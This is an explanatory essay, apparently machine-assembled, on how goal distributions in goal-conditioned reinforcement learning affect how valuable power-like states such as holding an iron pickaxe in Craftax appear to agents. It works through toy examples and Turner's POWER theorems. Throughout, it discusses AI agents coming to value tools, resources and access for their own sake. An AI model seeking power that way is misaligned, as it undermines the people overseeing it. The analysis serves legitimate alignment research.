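# Goals set by people and language models compared with uniformly drawn goals: which makes power-like states look more valuable?

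## The question and the ideas it needs

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one computer program, an *agent*, to pursue many different goals on command. The choice of which goals the agent practises on, and how often, can affect which situations it learns to treat as useful. Theoretical work on whether AI systems would seek power usually draws goals uniformly, so that every goal in some set is equally likely. In practice, people write the goals or a language model proposes them. Whether this difference matters, and in which direction, is largely unknown.

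For example, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) turned the survival game Craftax into a test with 512 goals. Some are easy, such as standing next to a tree, and others take a long expedition, such as reaching the fifth dungeon level. One goal is to own an iron pickaxe. The agent will rarely be given that goal, but it needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamond, so every goal that requires diamonds also requires the pickaxe. An agent with enough practice on the whole list might come to treat holding an iron pickaxe as a good position for almost any goal.

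But the iron pickaxe might not look valuable, because it doesn't help with most goals. The same researchers listed 136 goals for a simpler version of the game. Nine are to have a specific number of diamonds, from exactly one to exactly nine, and one is to have the iron pickaxe itself. For an agent that already has a stone pickaxe, the iron one helps little or not at all with the other 126. If goals are drawn uniformly from this list, the iron pickaxe therefore matters for about 7% of the goals the agent receives. A designer who gave those ten goals half of all the draws would raise the figure to 50% without changing the rules of the game.

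The case is partly hypothetical. In Matthews and colleagues' goal-by-goal results for one of their agents, the success rate after a billion steps of training was 0.00 for the iron pickaxe, against 0.91 for the stone pickaxe in the simpler game. An agent that never obtains a tool has little chance to learn what the tool is useful for.

### States, rewards and values

A *state* is the whole situation at one moment: the map, the creatures nearby, the player's health and the contents of the player's pack. The agent usually sees only part of it. An *action* is one move, such as stepping left, hitting the block in front or crafting a tool, and the rules of the game then produce the next state. After each step the training program issues a *reward*, a number the designers have assigned to what they want done. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy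 to collect more reward.

Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of waiting multiplies a reward by it. With γ = 0.99, a typical setting in these games, a reward of 1 shrinks to 0.82 after twenty steps of waiting and to 0.13 after two hundred. The *value function* V(s) puts this together. It is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy:

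V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

where E stands for the average over chance events and R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards of the coming steps. A state can have a high value although it pays nothing itself, because it lies on the way to something that does.

In practice a neural network estimates the value function, and researchers can probe the estimate by editing states. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) used this method on an agent that had trained for ten billion steps on the simpler game. The researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent faced a diamond with an iron pickaxe in its pack, and made copies without the pickaxe, without the diamond, and without either. In 95.6% of cases the network rated the original above all three copies, so it had learned to assign the highest value to having the diamond and the pickaxe together.

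The same network generally rated a fuller pack lower. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the packs between an early and a late moment of the same episode (one run of the game), the late pack lowered the estimate at both moments in 89.1% of 10,000 episodes. The reward scheme almost certainly explains this. The agent had no changing goals and earned one point for each achievement, the first time only, so a pack full of tools was a sign that it had already earned most of the points. Whether possessions look valuable to an agent therefore depends on what it is rewarded for.

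### Adding goals

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal as a compact description, which the agent receives as input, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. The policy and the value function then depend on both the state and the goal, so the value function is written V(s, g).

Suppose that a diamond is twenty steps away, reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the goal is to get a diamond, a state where the agent has an iron pickaxe is worth about 0.82. A state where the agent must first spend two hundred steps making one is worth about 0.11. If the goal is to stand next to grass, the two states are worth the same. The goal-conditioned value function gives each state a separate value for each goal. To measure how useful the pickaxe is in general, we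 have to average over goals, which requires choosing how much weight each goal gets.

Those weights are the *goal distribution*, the probability of drawing each goal. During training, the agent learns to maximise expected discounted reward averaged over the goals drawn. Matthews and colleagues define that average with a uniform distribution over their list of goals.

A uniform draw from 136 goals that researchers chose is still partly a human goal distribution, and 54 of those goals require some quantity of wood, stone, coal, iron, diamonds or saplings. In their main experiments, the researchers also drew only from goals that the agent had already achieved by accident at least once, so that it would not waste time on hopeless ones. The set therefore grew over time and favoured goals that an unskilled agent could stumble on. When the researchers drew from all 512 goals instead, every method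 did markedly worse.

The goals an agent receives as commands can also differ from the goals it learns about. A common technique, hindsight experience replay, reuses a failed attempt as practice for a goal that the agent reached along the way, which shifts learning towards goals that are easy to reach by chance. Matthews and colleagues propose a method that updates the agent's estimates for every goal on the list after every step. The distribution of commands then mainly determines what experience the agent gathers, and each goal gets an equal share of the learning from it.

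When the agent in this set-up reaches a goal, it immediately receives a new one and keeps the items it is carrying, but the value calculation treats the old episode as over. The agent therefore earns no credit for finishing one goal well equipped for the next. If a pickaxe looks valuable, it is because it helps with many goals considered separately.

### The crafting games

Most of the evidence comes from three related games. Minecraft is a commercial game in which the player gathers materials and builds things in a three-dimensional world. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a much simpler, flat relative of Minecraft made for research, with 17 actions and 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to collecting a diamond. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) presents two versions of the third game. Craftax-Classic, the simpler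 game in the examples above, is a rewrite of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster. The full Craftax is a larger game built on top of it, with nine floors, diamond tools, enchantments, upgradable character attributes and a final boss.

All of them have a chain of tools. In Crafter, the player collects wood, places a table and makes a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone and coal. The player then uses wood and stone to make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron, and uses more stone to build a furnace. With wood, coal and iron, a player standing near both the table and the furnace can make an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can mine diamonds. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) describes a similar chain in Minecraft, where mining stone takes a wooden pickaxe, iron takes a stone one, and gold and diamond take an iron one. The chain is long enough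 that people often don't finish it. Hafner recorded 100 games of Crafter by five experienced human players, who made an iron pickaxe in 26% of them and collected a diamond in 12%.

Machines have since done much better. By ten billion steps, the agent that Naderi and colleagues studied made the iron pickaxe in about 97% of episodes. In Minecraft, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) trained the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch, without human recordings. The agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) was the first to collect them after learning only from recorded play. Progress on the full Craftax took longer. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026), coding agents wrote and revised a game-playing program that reached the last floor in about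 50% of 2,048 fresh worlds and beat the boss in 28%. So the game itself is no longer the obstacle, and the 0.00 for the iron pickaxe reflects one way of training on many goals at once.

These games suit the question because anyone can tell from the rules what each tool makes possible. But their designers built them around tools that unlock other things, so findings from them may not apply to a kitchen or an office, where there may be no such progression.

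### Why the goal distribution matters

People come to want things for their own sake that they first wanted as a means to something else. Someone who has needed money for many different purposes may end up wanting it with no purpose in mind. The same could happen to a trained agent. If a state helps with most of the goals the agent has practised on, the agent might learn, as a shortcut, that the state is good, and keep acting on that even where the state serves no goal. Tools, supplies and access are likely examples, and an AI system that wanted them for their own sake would be worrying to deploy.

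*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a related problem, in which an assistant infers what a person wants from her choices. If she picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may eat them for the sake of something else, and common methods of learning rewards from choices do not separate the two. Although means and ends usually go together, the paper gives a simple example in which an agent that treats the means as ends produces very bad outcomes. The example shows how much harm the confusion can do, but not how likely a goal-conditioned agent is to go wrong, because the confusion in the paper comes from misreading a human and not from practice on many goals.

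The formal case that agents would gather power is a different argument, and it includes a distribution over goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In their worked examples, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that their measure of power, POWER, changes with the distribution, and that a sufficiently odd distribution gives a dead end the highest score.

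Nobody trains an agent on uniformly drawn rewards. Calculations that use them may understate how attractive power-like states become in training if real goals lean towards gathering materials and acquiring tools, and may overstate it if real goals are mostly things like making a meal, tidying a room or finishing a song.

### Three questions in one

Goals can be sorted by what satisfies them. A *resource goal* is to obtain materials, money or supplies. A *capability goal* is to gain a tool, skill, level or kind of access that brings further goals within reach. An *end-use goal* is one that somebody wants for its own result, such as a meal. A *power-like state* is one from which an agent can quickly reach many different goals. Its *contrast* is the difference in average value between it and a stated comparison state, such as the same moment in the game with a stone pickaxe instead of the iron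 one. The question "Do human goals make agents value power more?" combines three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

**Do people and language models propose more resource and capability goals than a uniform draw would?** We can answer this by counting the goals in their lists, but only after specifying the set that the uniform draw is from. Almost any list a person writes will have a larger share of resource goals than a draw from every possible arrangement of the game world. It may not have a larger share than a draw from the 136 goals of Craftax-Classic, since 60 of those (44%) are already for materials or tools.

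Favoring resource goals does not necessarily raise the contrast of power-like states. Collecting a sapling takes no tool, so a list with many sapling goals includes many resources but does not make having a pickaxe look more valuable. Decorating a house with diamonds is an end-use goal, yet it requires a pickaxe. The contrast depends on which states an agent passes through on the way to its goals, and the rules of the environment determine that as much as the wording of the goals does.

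**Do the goals used in training change how much an agent values tools?** Researchers compute the average value of a state over many goals, but the agent always knows its current goal. It could in principle value a pickaxe when it needs diamonds and ignore it when it needs grass. But its network has limited capacity, and a rough rule that tools are good is easy to learn, so it could also value the pickaxe when the goal is grass. A direct test would train separate copies of the same agent on uniformly drawn goals, goals set by people and goals set by language models, then compare how much each copy values the pickaxe. No published experiment appears to have done this.

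## How a goal distribution decides which states look valuable

A simple example shows how the choice of goals changes the value of a tool. An agent begins at a start state and has two moves. It can pick up a tool, which puts it in state T, or sit down in an armchair, which puts it in state D. From T, it can make one of three products in a single step, which puts it in state A, B or C. The agent can't return from T to the start, and it can't leave A, B, C or D.

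There are five possible goals: to be in T, A, B, C or D. The agent always takes the shortest route and receives a reward of 1, once, when it first reaches its goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of a state is

V*(s, g) = 0.9^d

where d is the number of steps from state s to goal g. The asterisk marks an optimal value, meaning the value for an agent that makes no mistakes. A goal that the state already satisfies is worth 1, and a goal that the agent can no longer reach is worth 0.

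| State | Goal T | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| T (tool) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D (armchair) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*GTRL* (2026), a paper on learning such values from recorded data, gives a second interpretation of these numbers. If every step has a 10% chance of ending the episode, the value is the probability that the agent reaches its goal before the episode ends.

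The start is worth 0.81 for goal A because the agent must pass through T and each leg of the trip is worth 0.9 (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) states the general rule that, in worlds without chance events, the value of a trip through a waypoint on a shortest path is the product of the values of its two legs.

### Averaging over goals

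The average value over goals multiplies each entry in a row by the probability of drawing that goal, and adds up the results:

V̄(s) = Σ p(g) · V*(s, g)

Here p(g) is the goal distribution, also called the goal prior. If it is uniform over the five goals, T has an average value of 0.2 × 1 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.74. The armchair is good for one goal in five, so its average is 0.20. The contrast between them is 0.54.

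The goal distribution can change while the world stays the same. In a tool-heavy distribution, the goal is the tool 40% of the time and each product 20% of the time. In another, the goal is always an end product, with each of the three equally likely. In a leisure distribution, the goal is the armchair 70% of the time and each product 10% of the time.

| Goal distribution | Average value of T | Average value of D | Contrast (T minus D) |
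|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over T, A, B, C, D | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Tool-heavy | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| End products only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Leisure | 0.27 | 0.70 | −0.43 |

How valuable T looks depends on which state it is compared with. Under the uniform distribution, the start has an average value of 0.85, so T looks better than the armchair but slightly worse than the start, from which the agent can still choose either. The comparison with the start also depends on how patient the agent is. With a discount factor below about 0.77, T has a higher average value than the start, because having the tool now outweighs still being able to choose the armchair.

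The size of the contrast also depends on how rewards are defined. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another common convention, in which the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the goal. On that scale, T averages −2.6 and D averages −8, so the contrast is 5.4 instead of 0.54. The order of the states is the same, but raw contrasts from experiments with different rewards are not comparable.

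### What happens when goal distributions mix

The optimal values in the table depend on the rules of the world and the discount factor, not on how likely each goal is. A state's average value is therefore linear in the goal probabilities. If half the goals come from the tool-heavy distribution and half from the leisure one, T is worth 0.605, the midpoint of 0.94 and 0.27, and D is worth 0.35. Anyone who has the values for each goal can find the averages for a new goal distribution by reweighting them.

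If the armchair has probability q and the three products share the rest, T is worth 0.9 × (1 − q) and D is worth q. D is therefore worth more than T only when the designer asks for the armchair more than about 47% of the time.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves the same linearity for the formal measure POWER. It also proves that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from one distribution to another cannot change a state's POWER by more than the total variation distance between them. This distance is the amount of probability one has to shift to turn one distribution into the other. The same limit holds for the averages here, since every value lies between 0 and 1. Going from the uniform to the tool-heavy distribution shifts 0.2 of the probability from the armchair to the tool. The average for T rises by 0.20 and the average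 for D falls by 0.20, which are the largest changes the limit allows.

If two lists of goals differ in only a tenth of their probability, the average value of any state differs by at most 0.1 and any contrast by at most 0.2. A slight lean towards tools in a list written by people therefore can't change optimal values hugely, though it could still matter where the contrast was tiny to begin with.

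### Asking for tools and needing tools

The average value of T comes from *direct credit*, for goals that the state itself satisfies, and *instrumental credit*, for its use in reaching other goals.

| Goal distribution | Direct credit of T | Instrumental credit of T | Average value of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Tool-heavy | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| End products only | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
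| Leisure | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

T's instrumental credit is 0.54 under both the uniform and the tool-heavy distribution, because the three products have a combined probability of 0.6 in each. The rise in T's total credit from 0.74 to 0.94 is therefore all direct credit. The designer asked for the tool more often, so having it counted as success more often, but it became no more useful for reaching other goals. The contrast with the armchair rose by 0.40, half of that because the armchair lost its only goal.

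Under the end-product distribution, T is worth 0.90, well above its value under the uniform distribution, even though nobody asks for the tool itself. All of that value is instrumental. A list with no capability goals can make a capability look very valuable if the things people want require it. The tool looks low in value under the leisure distribution because people there mostly want a seat.

We can roughly estimate the value of the iron pickaxe in the same way. We assume that all nine diamond goals in the 136-goal list are 20 steps away with the pickaxe and 220 steps away without it. This is generous, since nine diamonds take longer to collect than one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the pickaxe then adds about 0.71 to the value of each diamond goal and about 0.87 to the value of the goal of owning an iron pickaxe. We treat the other 126 goals as unaffected. If goals are drawn uniformly,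 the contrast is only about 0.05, nearly all of it from the diamond goals.

The contrast can rise in two quite different ways. If the nine diamond goals and the pickaxe goal share half of all draws equally, the contrast rises to about 0.36, and 88% of that comes from the diamond goals. If the pickaxe goal alone gets half of the draws, the contrast is about 0.46, and 95% of that comes from the pickaxe goal itself. A researcher who measured only the totals would see an agent that values pickaxes in both cases, but only the first case is evidence that the pickaxe is useful for other things.

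Under a uniform distribution over states, instrumental credit matches a measure that economists already use for networks. Tsakas (2016), in *On Decay Centrality*, studies the sum of δ^d over all other nodes in a network, where d is the distance to each node and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Instrumental credit is this sum divided by the number of goals, with the discount factor as δ. For T, the sum is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so instrumental credit is 2.7 / 5 = 0.54.

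Tsakas shows that when δ is low enough, the top-scoring nodes are among those with the most neighbours. When δ is close to 1, they are among those with the smallest total distance to all other nodes. In simulations of random networks, choosing by number of neighbours when δ was below 0.5 and by total distance when it was above 0.5 nearly always picked a node at or near the top. The results are for connected networks in which every link works both ways, so they don't carry over exactly to a world with an inescapable armchair or to a game in which the player uses up materials. But they suggest that for the patient agents in the crafting games, whose discount factors are around 0.99, a good position is not too far from anything, even if it has few goals right next to it.

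### The part that depends on the goal

We can write any value as the state's average plus a remainder that depends on the goal:

V*(s, g) = V̄(s) + r(s, g)

Under the uniform distribution, T has an average value of 0.74. The remainder is +0.26 for goal T, +0.16 for each of the three products and −0.74 for the armchair. The remainders add up to zero when weighted by the goal probabilities.

A state's average optimal value across goals is the best single guess, by squared error, for someone who can see the state but not the goal. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) look for such a guess: a function of the state, Φ, that comes as close as possible, in squared error, to the optimal values across a distribution of tasks. They then use Φ to guide an agent on a new task by adding a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′. Extra rewards of this form can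 speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal.

In the small world, with Φ set to the average under the uniform distribution, the hint for moving from the start to the tool (T) is −0.18 and the hint for moving to the armchair is −0.67. These hints push the agent towards the tool before it has learned anything about its task. With the leisure average, the hints are −0.63 for the tool and −0.24 for the armchair, so they push the agent towards the armchair instead. An average over goals can therefore shape behaviour when someone builds it into the training. This example doesn't show whether ordinary goal-conditioned networks learn such an average on their own.

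The remainder also gives us a second measure, the share of all variation in V*(s, g) that the state alone explains:

share = variance of V̄(s) across states / variance of V*(s, g) across states and goals

A share of 0 means every state has the same average value, so knowing the state without the goal doesn't help predict the value. A share of 1 means a state's value doesn't depend on the goal. If we count T and D equally, the state explains 33% of the variation under the uniform distribution, 99% under the tool-heavy one, 100% under the end-product one, and 20% under the leisure one.

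This measure can rank distributions differently from the contrast. The tool-heavy distribution gives the larger contrast, 0.94 against 0.90, but the end-product distribution gives the larger share. When people ask only for the three products, T is worth 0.9 and D is worth nothing whatever the goal is, so an agent could ignore the goal and still value both states perfectly. If a network does learn the rough rule that tools are good, it would presumably do so most readily in a case like this, where using the rule doesn't reduce accuracy.

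The share doesn't depend on the units of reward, and it is the same whether the agent loses a point per step or earns one at the end. But it depends heavily on which states are included. If we count all six states equally, including the start and the three products, the shares for the uniform and tool-heavy distributions become 38% and 61%. An experimenter who reports a share should therefore say where the states came from.

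### POWER

The formal measure from Turner and colleagues builds on the same average, with two corrections:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

In this setting, a goal is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state. The agent receives a state's reward at every step it spends there. V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s under R. E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The difference is the reward the agent can still collect in later steps.

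The factor in front keeps POWER on a fixed scale. Without it, the average would grow without limit as the discount factor approached 1, as Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical review of these arguments. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every future step adds up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The factor is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, so the POWER is 1. In effect, POWER is a weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect from the next step onwards, with more weight on the sooner ones.

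Suppose the agent can stay in any of the five states for as long as it likes, and each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. From the armchair, D, it can only stay put, so its expected reward is 0.5, which is the POWER of D. From T it can choose whichever of four states, including T itself, has the highest reward. The expected maximum of four such draws is 0.8, so T has a POWER of 0.8.

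The move that is optimal for most goals can lead to a state with lower POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. POWER measures how well an agent can do on average, not how often a move is optimal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees instead of rewards at every step and proves that there are many options no such notion of power can rank without some information about the agent's final goals.

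### What subtracting the present reward removes

When goals give their reward once, on arrival, the goal of having the tool gives a reward of 1 at T, and subtracting the present reward removes it. The same happens to the armchair goal at D. This leaves T with 0.54 under both the uniform and the tool-heavy distribution, so T no longer gains anything from the extra requests for tools. D is left with 0 under all four distributions because the armchair doesn't help achieve any other goal. T therefore beats D under the leisure distribution too, by 0.27 to 0.

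The subtraction does not change the value of states on the way to T, such as the start, because the agent doesn't have the tool yet and so has no present reward to subtract. The tool goal contributes 0.18 to the start's average value under the uniform distribution and 0.36 under the tool-heavy one. The start's total happens to stay at 0.85 because it loses the 0.18 that came from the armchair goal.

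Suppose we add a workbench, a state whose only exit leads to T in one step. Its average value is 0.9 times that of T, which is 0.67 under the uniform distribution and 0.85 under the tool-heavy one. The entire rise comes from requests for the tool, and the subtraction removes none of it. For the workbench, this rise is instrumental credit, because the workbench is useful for getting the tool.

In a crafting game, most tools are also steps towards better tools. If a list of goals includes many requests for iron pickaxes, the iron pickaxe gets direct credit, and the stone pickaxe, the furnace and the table get instrumental credit. A researcher who removed direct credit state by state could therefore still find that the early tools look more useful than under a uniform draw, even if nobody wanted anything that an iron pickaxe can make or mine. To separate the effect of tool goals from that of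 end-use goals, the researcher would have to drop all tool goals from the average and measure what the end-use goals contribute.

Subtracting the present reward also has less effect when rewards continue, because POWER still counts the reward for staying in a state. If the agent earns 1 for every step that it has the tool, and can keep it forever, the goal of having the tool is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 at T. Subtracting the present reward leaves 9, and multiplying by one ninth gives a POWER of 1, the highest possible score. Averaged over the five single-state goals, T has a POWER of 0.8 under the uniform distribution and 1.0 under the tool-heavy one, so in this case the requests for tools do raise T's POWER.

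### When the agent is not optimal

All of these values assume an agent that always finds the best route. If the agent has never learned how to make product C, T is worth nothing for goal C, and T's average value under the uniform distribution falls from 0.74 to 0.56, even though the world and the goals are the same.

Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best one that exists. In their example, an agent can take one of two branches. The first leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of them each require one specific action out of an enormous number. An optimal agent has more options on the second branch, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two outcomes, so in practice it has more options on the first.

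During training, the goal distribution sets the weights in the average and also changes the values being averaged, because it affects which skills the agent practises. The average is therefore no longer linear in the goal probabilities. An agent that receives many requests for diamonds may learn to mine them. The iron pickaxe then gains value both because diamonds are requested more often and because the agent can now get them. If the requests are so hard that the agent never succeeds, as with the agent that made no iron pickaxes after a billion steps, more of them may add nothing.

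## What a uniform distribution over goals can mean

To draw goals uniformly, researchers must first decide what counts as one goal. They do this in at least three ways, which lead to different conclusions about how valuable a tool is.

In the independent uniform rewards of Turner and colleagues, a goal is a complete table with a reward for every state. An agent with such a goal prefers some states to others but gets some reward in almost all of them. Much of the research on goal-conditioned agents instead uses a single target state, which is worth 1 while all the others are worth 0, and every state is equally likely to be the target. Other researchers write a list of goals, such as the one for Craftax, and give each the same probability. One goal on such a list can cover a huge number of states. For example, an agent can stand next to a tree in many places, with any combination of things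 in its pack.

These choices give different POWER scores in the small world from the previous section, where the agent can make three products with the tool (T) but none from the armchair (D). The table assumes that rewards continue as long as the agent stays in a state. The written list has two items, "make a product" and "sit in the armchair".

| What is uniform | POWER of T | POWER of D | Contrast |
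|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reward on each of the five states | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Single target, any of the five states | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Written list of two items | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

When rewards are independent, getting stuck in the armchair is tolerable because the armchair is worth 0.5 on average. When each goal is a single target, the armchair is useless for four goals out of five. The written list counts the three products as one goal instead of three, so the tool is no longer ahead.

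Listing all five states separately would give the same scores as single targets. Splitting one item into several can therefore make a tool look more valuable without any change in what people want. On the Craftax-Classic list, merging the nine diamond goals into one would cut the share of goals for which the iron pickaxe matters from about 7% to under 2%.

Some distributions fall between single-target goals and goals that give every state its own reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), a paper on preparing agents for tasks they learn about only after training, defines goals that place positive and negative rewards on several random states. With one rewarded state, the goal is a single target. As the number of rewarded states grows, with suitable scaling, the goals approach "white noise", in which each state's reward is random and independent of the others.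 Those rewards follow a bell curve instead of a uniform distribution, but every state's reward still counts toward the goal.

Completely random tables of rewards are a poor choice for training because they contain no pattern for a network to learn. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) therefore uses a mixture in which a third of the training goals are single targets, a third are random linear functions of the state, and a third are random neural networks. This mixture is uniform in another sense, since it gives equal weight to three families of goals. The paper describes it as a design choice, which designers can adjust if they know something about the later tasks.

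### What exact targets demand

Human goals may not lean towards resources any more than uniformly drawn single targets do. Suppose a game counts six materials, from 0 to 9 of each, and each of the million possible combinations is equally likely to be the target. The average target has 27 items, 4.5 of each material. Any given material, such as diamond, appears in 90% of targets, 53% of targets include all six, and only one target is an empty pack.

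An agent that starts with no diamonds therefore needs an iron pickaxe for at least 90% of these goals, compared with about 7% of the goals on the Craftax-Classic list. People rarely want exact amounts of several items at once, such as four diamonds, seven saplings and two lumps of coal. Goals drawn uniformly from raw states can easily require more resources than the goals people set.

Such targets are also almost impossible to reach. Even experienced human players seldom collected a single diamond in Crafter. A complete state also specifies the map, the creatures and the player's health, and most combinations of such details never occur in play. Exact targets are even harder to reach in continuous worlds. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* points out that a policy with some randomness usually has zero probability of reaching one exact point, so a reward of 1 at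 that point leaves every value at zero unless designers rescale the reward.

Goals that demand many resources can still produce a small contrast, because they take longer to reach and discounting reduces their value. In the rough estimate from the previous section, the iron pickaxe added 0.71 to the value of each diamond goal. Nearly every uniformly drawn inventory target requires the pickaxe, so its contrast would be 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64 if the agent could collect everything else instantly, compared with 0.05 for the written list. But if collecting the rest takes another 500 steps, discounting reduces the 0.64 to about 0.004, less than a tenth of the figure for the list.

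Exact targets can even make possessions a drawback. An agent with an empty pack can in principle reach every target, but one with five diamonds and no way to get rid of them can't reach any target with four or fewer diamonds, which rules out half of all targets. If an agent has nine of every material and can't use any of them up, it satisfies one target in a million and can never reach another.

People more often set a minimum and leave the rest unspecified. Someone who wants a diamond is usually content with two and doesn't mind how much coal comes with them, so extra materials rarely do harm under such goals. The Craftax-Classic list is a partial exception because it specifies exact numbers of diamonds.

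### What the permutation theorems prove

If the goal is always the armchair, the armchair has a POWER of 1 and the tool has a POWER of 0. A distribution can favour any state in this way, so Turner and colleagues look for statements that hold for most distributions. They define "most" by shuffling which states get which rewards.

Each policy produces a record of how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state, and the set of these records describes the agent's options from its current state. One state has at least as many options as a second if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second state's set into part of the first's. From the armchair (D), the agent can only stay there forever. From T, it can also stay forever, which is the same option with the labels D and T swapped, or it can go on to A, B or C.

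Take any goal distribution under which the armchair has more POWER than the tool. Swapping the rewards of D and T in every goal produces a distribution under which the tool has more. This swap never turns two different distributions into the same one, so at least as many of a distribution's shuffled versions give the tool more POWER as give the armchair more. A companion theorem gives a similar result for actions. Under certain conditions, the action that keeps more options open is optimal at least as often across the shuffled versions.

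The leisure distribution from the previous section gives the armchair a probability of 70%, each product 10% and the tool 0%. Shuffling these numbers over the five states produces 20 different distributions. If rewards continue while the agent stays in a state, the tool has more POWER in 16 of them, which agrees with the theorem. The armchair has more in the four where it keeps its 70%, including the original leisure distribution.

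When each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, shuffling the rewards among states leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The theorem therefore applies to this distribution directly, and the tool must have at least as much POWER as the armchair. For goals that people set, the theorem applies only to the whole collection of shuffled versions, including many that nobody would choose.

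Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count all the shuffled versions equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This difficulty is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it.

Averaging the scores of the 20 shuffled versions gives the same score as the single-target distribution. Average value is linear in the goal probabilities, so the average of the scores is the score for the average distribution, which gives each of the five states 20%. Appealing to "most" distributions relies on the same assumption of ignorance as using the uniform distribution.

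*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the counting to agents that are not optimal. Its simplest example is a game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: the player dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and dying is best in two of them. An agent that picks the best ending therefore survives in the other four.

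Their proof relies on a change of goal being able to redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to a larger one. This is true of an agent that plans perfectly and of a simple learner that finds out by trial and error which of five opening moves yields the most reward, but not of an agent that makes the same move whatever its goal is.

The result also requires the shuffled goals to belong to the set we are considering. If we only allow goals that people might plausibly give an agent, some shuffled goals may fall outside the set. For example, swapping the reward for a cooked meal with the reward for standing in a particular corner produces a goal that hardly anyone would set. The result can then fail, and we have to find out which goals the set contains.

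The theorems are even harder to apply to a crafting game, because making an iron pickaxe uses up wood, coal and iron. The agent gives up some options as it gains others, and neither set necessarily contains a copy of the other. The theorems also don't prove that agents accumulate resources, though Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents do.

### Which places score highest

With independent uniform rewards, we can also calculate which states have the most POWER. Suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. If it cares only about the next step, a cell's POWER is the expected value of the best reward within one move of that cell. The expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1). The agent has five choices in the centre, so the centre's POWER is 5/6, or 0.83. It has four choices on an edge, for a POWER of 0.80,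 and three in a corner, for a POWER of 0.75.

Simulations of mazes with rewards of this kind show the same pattern. With a discount factor of 0.01, junctions all have about the same POWER, which is higher than that of corridors, and dead ends have the least. When the discount factor rises to 0.99, the highest scores are in a few cells near the centre of the maze. A junction within seven steps of every other cell then has higher POWER than one ten steps from the far corner, although both give the agent the same number of moves. The same shift appears on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

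When the agent is patient, the peak in POWER covers fewer cells but isn't necessarily higher. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With a discount factor of 0.99, the POWER of the small grid's centre can therefore exceed that of a corner, two moves away, by at most 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the agent that looks one step ahead. The difference is small because a patient agent can walk to the centre whenever it needs to. Having an iron pickaxe can make a much larger difference to POWER, because making one takes two hundred steps.

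These grids contain nothing to collect, so their only power-like states are the central cells. They confirm that POWER matches intuition about position when every cell is equally likely to matter. If most of the reward were always in one corner, the cells with the highest POWER would be near that corner.

### How finely to divide the world

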